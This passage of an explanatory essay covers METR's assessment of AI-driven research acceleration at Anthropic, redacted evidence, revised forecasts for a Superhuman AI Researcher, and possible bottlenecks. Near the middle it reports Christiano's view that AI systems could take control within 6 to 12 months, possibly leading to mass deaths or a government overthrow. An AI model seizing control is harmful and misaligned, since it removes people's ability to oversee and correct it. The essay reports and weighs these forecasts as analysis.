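The gap between 1.9x and 1.4x may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the growth since, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The unreleased models also affect the gap. Anthropic's own estimate, published with Haiku 5.5, was 1.7x, and METR's was higher because it included newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

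METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large role late in 2025. On that guess, an overall pace of 1.9x would include a research speed-up from AI of about 1.7x (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains. Those using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double their estimate from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. But they need not contradict the measurement, because if 45% of the research process ran 12 times as fast and the rest had not changed, the whole process would run 1.7 times as fast.

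People were still in charge of the research. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI mostly assisted them and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. METR also looked for limits in algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found no significant limit that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

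If the estimates are roughly right, research at one leading company had become well over one and a half times as fast while AI still lacked abilities that most people consider essential. That is strong evidence against a strict version of stretch first, but it doesn't settle whether the speed-up will keep growing.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

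METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access and for free use of their models. Critics doubt that it can act as a real check on them. It has at least contradicted Anthropic. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR, which saw the private version, calculated 1.97x from one of its leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

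### Forecasts after the assessment

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply. The forecasts now focus on the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace the best human AI researchers in every part of their work, a higher bar than an Automated Coder. Lifland's median date for it moved from about 2030 to 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and under his version of the model there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026.

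Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7x speed-up in overall progress is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Part of AI progress comes from more computing power, which faster employees don't supply. If computing power accounted for half of progress and its contribution had not accelerated, the other half would have to run 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to reach 1.7x.

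They made the forecast in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Run the full model and keep only the simulations that match 1.7x | February 2027 |

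The methods agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on data from a single company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The last method deserves the least weight because it keeps only the few simulations that matched a result that was very unlikely under the model, and the forecasters could not establish why the model had been wrong. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted dates became later.

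They also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will exist before 2028. They define this as AI that is as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to AGI as defined here. They therefore forecast that takeoff will come first and leave only a short stretch, perhaps months, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.

Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Christiano thinks AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months. He told an audience that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that killed very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of the government. He is a member of OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should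 they be?* (2026) quotes the remark and calls such short timelines an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks.

His new view fits only part of his 2018 essay. As he argued there, AI began to speed up research long before it could do all of it. But the world economy grows by about 3% a year, and at that rate it takes more than 20 years to double. If takeoff came in 2027, the economy would not have first doubled over four years, so by his own definition the takeoff would not be slow. One explanation is that AI has so far affected research much more than everything else.

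Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks forecasters are right to move their dates earlier, though he worries that some are moving them too far. He also thinks they should have made much of this change months ago, because METR's findings matched what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying about their own progress. The report changed his expectations only slightly.

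### What could still slow it down

Benchmarks may exaggerate the acceleration. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks that a computer can check, and Naam found that success on such tasks has far exceeded success on real work inside OpenAI and Google. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high, along with the possibility that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical effects.

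If the true acceleration is 1.4x, as estimated from all developers' models, and AI accounts for 80% of it, the research speed-up is about 1.3x. That is around the top of the 1.15x to 1.3x range that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for the year. At a steady 1.3x, the last stretch in the 60-month example would take nearly four years.

Computing power could tightly limit how much AI speeds up research. An experiment that needs a week on 1,000 chips still takes a week, even if AI designs it in a minute. If researchers spend half their calendar time waiting for results and AI cannot shorten the wait, research can go at most twice as fast. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder as it advances and depends on growing computing power, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation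 of its report.

Companies can get around part of this limit by using AI to pick experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and make software efficient enough to run more experiments on the same chips. METR didn't find a bottleneck, which is some evidence that this is working. But a speed-up that will level off at 2x also passes through 1.7x, so the measured speed-up can't show whether Anthropic is approaching such a cap. A rise above 3x would be much stronger evidence, since it would rule out the lower caps, which lengthen the last stretch most.

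Finally, faster research may not supply everything that is missing. If continual learning needs a new method, faster research should bring it sooner. But AI can get practice only by doing the work and waiting to see what happens, so Reed expects a slow last stretch even after AI research is automated.

Suppose 12 of the 60 months are this kind of waiting, which research can't shorten. With a speed-up that starts at 2x and grows without limit, researchers would finish the other 48 months of work in about 13. If the waiting began only then, the stretch would take 25 months instead of 14. If companies had put AI to work in all those offices at the start, the results would come in during the research, and the waiting would add almost nothing.
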